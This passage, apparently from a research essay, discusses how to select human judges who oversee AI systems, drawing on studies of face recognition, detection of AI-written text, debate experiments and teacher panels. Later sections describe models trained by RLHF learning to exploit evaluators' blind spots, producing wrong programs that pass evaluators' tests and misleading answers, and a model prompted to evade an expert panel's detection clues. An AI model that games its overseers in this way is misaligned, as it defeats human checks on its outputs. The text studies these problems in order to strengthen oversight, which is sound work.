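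A developer can also separate questions of accuracy from questions of tone and offence. InstructGPT's annotators rated each output's overall quality and separately recorded whether it contained made-up facts and whether it denigrated a protected group. An overall rating can't be divided up afterwards, because it doesn't show whether an annotator marked an answer down for being wrong or for being rude. A developer could assign the check for made-up facts to people who had passed an accuracy test, and collect views on tone and offence from a broad sample who had only shown that they read the texts carefully. This would also limit the side effects of accuracy tests, since work samples can produce large gaps between racial groups.

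## Does judging skill carry over to supervising AI systems?

An annotator who passed a test on maths solutions may be checking legal summaries a month later. Developers can't write a new test for every kind of output, so they have to assume that people who judge one kind well will also judge others well.

### One skill or many?

Psychologists have examined whether people who are good at one kind of judgment about others are also good at other kinds. *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy* (Schlegel, Boone and Hall, 2017) pooled 622 correlations between tests of how accurately people judge others' emotions, intentions, personality or truthfulness. The data covered 135 tests and 13,683 people. The average correlation between two tests was 0.19, and it was higher when the tests were similar in subject and method.

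Luck in short tests makes the correlation between scores lower than the correlation between the skills behind them. If the tests have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the correlation between the skills is

$$r_{\text{skills}} = \frac{r_{\text{scores}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.38. That is close to the correlation of 0.39 that Tetlock found between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialties. Skill at judging people therefore seems to be partly general but mostly specific to the task.

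A developer who tests the wrong skill loses most of the benefit of selection. In the running example, keeping the top tenth of candidates on a 30-item test of the job itself gained 9.5 points. With a different test whose scores correlated at 0.19 with scores on that one, the gain would be about 4 points. Reading people differs from reading arguments, so the figure for overseers could be higher or lower.

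### Super-recognisers

Research on face recognition shows in more detail how far an exceptional skill extends. Super-recognisers score near the top on face recognition tests. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for them in an Australian police force. About 1,600 staff completed three online tests, and 54 averaged more than 1.7 standard deviations above the norm. Weeks later, 38 of the 54 took further tests in a laboratory.

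All but two of the 38 outscored the average student in the comparison groups, so the screening had found real skill. But 12 no longer reached the 1.7 mark on either the memory tests or the matching tests, as expected from regression to the mean. The 11 people who had passed the mark on every screening test, rather than just on average, kept more of their lead, scoring 2.07 standard deviations above the students at matching faces, compared with 1.68 for the whole group.

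The super-recognisers' advantage shrank as the tasks became less like the ones that had identified them:

| Task | Lead over students, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Matching faces | 1.56 |
| Matching bodies with the face hidden | 1.36 |
| Matching and remembering houses | 0.86 |
| Remembering which scene a face had appeared in | 0.05 |

Police officers who volunteer for such a study may try harder than students do. But more effort should also have improved their memory of the scenes, and they remembered the scenes no better than the students did.

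Selection worked about as well as professional training on some tasks. When people had to find a match in a list of similar faces, the super-recognisers were as accurate as forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living. When they compared selfies with passport photos, only the strictly selected group was as accurate as the examiners. Dunn and colleagues mention other studies in which super-recognisers made more high-confidence errors than examiners, so people selected for accuracy may not be well calibrated.

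Group averages hide large differences between individuals. *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* reports that 32 super-recognisers beat matched controls at perceiving, matching and remembering faces. But in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, only four of seven super-recognisers beat the controls at matching, and only one of those four also beat them at memory. In *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, every super-recogniser had earlier got full marks on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, yet some were no better than ordinary people on the new matching tasks. A developer would therefore still have to test each candidate overseer on the job in question.

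*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested super-recognisers on a task closer to AI oversight. The fake faces came from StyleGAN3, which trains one neural network to draw faces that a second network cannot tell from photographs. Some participants first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and practised with feedback. The table gives each group's d′.

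| | No training | Five minutes' training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |

A negative d′ means that people did worse than if they had guessed, which happened because the fakes looked more real than the photographs. Super-recognisers did clearly better than other people, but without training they still did no better than guessing. Selection and training each raised d′ by about half a point, and only trained super-recognisers could reliably spot the fakes.

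Gray and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which untrained super-recognisers did better than chance on faces from StyleGAN2, the previous version of the program. They think the newer faces are more realistic. If so, a skill that was useful with one version of an AI system was almost no use with the next.

### Recognising AI-written text

Some people are extremely good at recognising text written by AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired five freelancers to read 60 magazine and newspaper articles. People wrote half of the articles, and GPT-4o wrote the rest from the same headlines. Four freelancers rarely used AI or used it only for purposes other than writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth, who edited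 AI-written text every day, was almost always right.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten writers and editors who often used language models, and gave them five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the recruits got at least four right and then judged the rest of the 60 articles. Four reached the pass mark of 54 and joined the original top performer on a panel of five experts.

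The freelancers' habits were a useful credential but not a sufficient one, since only four of the ten recruits passed. Some of the others may have been unlucky, because someone who is right 80% of the time has a 26% chance of failing a five-item test with this pass mark. Someone who guesses has a 19% chance of passing. The relevant background seems to have been quite specific, though with so few people this is only a hint. One of the four weak judges used AI every day, but not for writing, and the other three worked with text but had little or no experience of AI.

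Confidence was again a poor guide to judging skill. On a scale from 1 to 5, the weak judges averaged 4.0 and the experts averaged 4.4.

Russell and colleagues tested the panel on 240 new articles, as a developer should after any selection. The panel's majority verdict was wrong on one of them. Pangram, a commercial detection program, did nearly as well. But the individual experts did not all hold up equally well, as their accuracy on articles by older and newer models shows:

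| Expert | 180 articles, half by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 120 articles, half by o1-pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 96% | 53% |
| 4 | 93% | 100% |
| 5 | 96% | 97% |

After 180 articles, Expert 3 was tied for second place. OpenAI then released o1-pro, and Expert 3 identified only 17% of its articles as AI-written. Expert 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. A reliability estimate from the first 180 articles could not have predicted this drop, because it measures only how well a score predicts performance on more articles of the same kind.

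For the last 60 articles, Russell and colleagues tried to fool the panel. They paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. Expert 3 caught none of these articles, but the others caught between 87% and 100%, and the majority was right every time. The experts looked for different things. One noticed how often characters were called Emily or Sarah, another considered whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third looked at how the article flowed. This supports choosing a panel whose members make different mistakes, since no single change in the model's style misled more than a minority of the experts.

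A panel like this costs about $10 per article, at $2 per verdict. Its job also differs from that of most overseers, because experts can recognise an AI's style without knowing whether what it wrote is true. Facts played little part in the experts' explanations.

### Judging debates

Experiments on debate come closer to the skill overseers need. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people stood in for the AI systems. Two debaters who had read a science fiction story defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which software confirmed were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided after each round whether to continue. In a second format, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the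 time.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. This 10-point gain did not require better judges, and it is about as large as the gain from keeping the top tenth of candidates in the running example.

All 19 participants worked for New York University during the experiment and served as both debaters and judges. They included 12 members of the university's debating team and six of the researchers, so their skill at following an argument probably varied less than it would among ordinary applicants.

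The judges still differed in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, an average of 18 each, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. There were 154 debates with human debaters, so at most eight people can have judged 18 or more. If eight judges each had an 84% chance of being right in every debate, two or more of them would have perfect records over 18 debates about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the best judges were more skilled, though it is weaker if one of the two judged most of the 36. The main analysis compares formats rather than people and doesn't show why the best judges were more accurate.

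The judges' mistakes are more informative. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded every cause they found:

- In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.
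- In 17%, the judge misread the question.

Several of these mistakes come from carelessness rather than poor reasoning. A developer could prevent the early stopping by requiring a second round, which would be much easier than finding judges patient enough to ask for one. The judges were also overconfident. When they ended a debate at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Consultancy seems to require a different skill. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in half of all the mistakes the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser. A judge who is good at weighing two prepared arguments may not be good at this kind of questioning, just as a good judge of recorded interviews may be a poor interrogator.

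Later experiments used language models as debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges answered 88% of similar reading questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with different beliefs about COVID-19 and found that debate improved accuracy by about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only 5 points for sceptics. A judge's opinions may therefore matter as much as general ability when the subject is controversial. The experiments with science fiction stories could not test this because judges had no prior opinions about the stories.

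People find it harder to judge well when they have a reason to trust the model. In both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. None of the simple oversight methods had an overall advantage, and people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. An oversight test should therefore include a model that has a good reputation but makes some serious mistakes, as the study of radiologists did.

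### Checking an AI system's assessments

The teaching experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of the planted errors, had a more realistic task than the debate judges. All 12 came from universities in Taiwan and had taught. They first scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pace. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could change their own scores.

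Before the experts saw the AI's scores, the best expert's scores differed from the group's consensus by an average of 0.58 points on a five-point scale, and the worst expert's by 1.00. Each expert gave 120 scores. If the size of a person's errors has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, luck would separate the best and worst of 12 equally skilled people by only about 0.24 points. Much of the gap is therefore probably real, but it may reflect taste rather than accuracy, because the consensus was the experts' own average.

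A developer would most like to know whether the most accurate scorers were also the best at correcting the AI system, but the main results can't show this because they don't include how often each expert caught planted errors. The comparison would be imprecise anyway, because each expert saw only 26 valid planted errors. With an average catch rate of 44%, chance alone gives each expert's rate a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

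The experts caught 51% of undeserved praise and 40% of undeserved criticism. They seldom acted on their doubts, changing their own scores 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Whether that is a failure depends on the job. An expert who distrusts a false score can reasonably leave their own score alone, but an overseer who doubts an output still has to decide whether to approve or block it.

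All 12 experts missed one real mistake that the AI system detected. A biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. One expert admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge. Choosing the best scorer from this group or taking a majority vote would not have caught the mistake, but adding a biologist probably would have.

Developers who want to run such tests need material with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws*, released in 2025, consists of five data sets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts have either confirmed each answer or marked where it goes wrong. Testing the same candidates on all five sets would show directly how much of error-finding is a general skill. The Lojban items are especially useful because hardly any candidates will already know the language.

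### When the model learns from the judge

All these tests measure how well a judge evaluates outputs that nobody had optimized to please that judge. In RLHF, the model changes in response to the judge's verdicts, so a judge's score from before training may not hold afterwards.

Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake equally often. Fay catches 99% of nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth. Gus catches 95% of the nine and 40% of the tenth. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, both catch about 90% of the mistakes, and a developer would have no reason to prefer either. Now suppose the developer trains one copy of the model on Fay's approval and another on Gus's. By the formula from the first section, the frequency of each kind of mistake is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the judge's chance of approving it. With $\beta = 5$, the results are:

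| | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught before training | 90% | 90% |
| Share of mistakes that are of the tenth kind, before training | 10% | 10% |
| Share of mistakes that are of the tenth kind, after training | 90% | 63% |
| Mistakes caught after training | 18% | 60% |

Neither judge has become worse, but the mistakes that remain are mainly the ones they miss. A developer should therefore look at candidates' scores on the kinds of mistake they are worst at catching, as well as their average scores. This requires a longer test, because each kind of mistake needs enough items for its own score.

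Wen and colleagues tried to measure this effect with human evaluators. They hired 35 teachers, writers, students and others to check answers about long passages, and ten students with Python experience to check programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

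| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar answers | 41% | 65% | 71% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 47% | 70% | 76% |
| Programs, simple tests | 30% | 48% | 90% |

The programming task shows how a judge's method can stop working. In a pilot study, evaluators usually ran a program on two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed every test the evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't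 explain why they did worse.

The bugs that Chandna and colleagues found make the size of the effect uncertain. But how the programs got past the evaluators is still a plausible account of what could go wrong when a reward copies a judge's shortcut.

Even taken at face value, the experiment does not show whether better judges are harder to mislead. Wen and colleagues checked that their evaluators were competent but did not compare people of different ability, a limitation they acknowledge. About a quarter of the people who checked passages did not get worse at it. They may have been more resistant or just lucky, and only a second test could show which. Another result is more encouraging for selection. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being right instead of for winning approval, its wrong answers misled people far less. A model gains less by persuading people of falsehoods when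 the verdicts used to train it are closer to the truth.

As a precaution, developers can retest overseers on the trained model's own outputs, using answers from a slower, better-informed team. They can also keep a few good judges out of training. If those judges start rejecting many outputs that the training judges approve, the model has probably learned the training judges' weaknesses. This wouldn't reveal weaknesses that both groups share. Russell and colleagues' panel is a hopeful precedent, since four of its five members withstood articles written to evade them. But o1-pro, which wrote those articles, was only following written advice. A model trained on thousands of the panel's verdicts could find weaknesses that the experts didn't know they had.

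### Judging skill and stronger debaters

Irving and Askell's threshold model implies that stronger debaters help judges who are above some level of skill. Michael and colleagues found some evidence of this when they ran debates and consultancies with either skilled people or GPT-4, which argued less well. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies.

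This pattern would be expected if the judges were above the threshold for these questions. However, the 12-point difference between the two changes is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. People and GPT-4 also differed in more than skill. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story, and it was so poor at lying that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues add that their human debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies.

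None of these experiments varied the judges' skill and the debaters' skill together. To test the threshold model, researchers could group judges by their scores on a screening test and have each group judge debates between increasingly capable systems. If there is a threshold, the better judges should become more accurate as the debaters improve, and the weaker judges less accurate. If accuracy rises for everyone, selecting judges matters less than training debaters.

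The AISI post on systematic human error warns that debaters may steer disputes toward questions that people reliably get wrong. This might also lower accuracy for everyone. If even the best candidates get those questions wrong, choosing a different judge won't help, so the developer has to change the questions that reach the judge.
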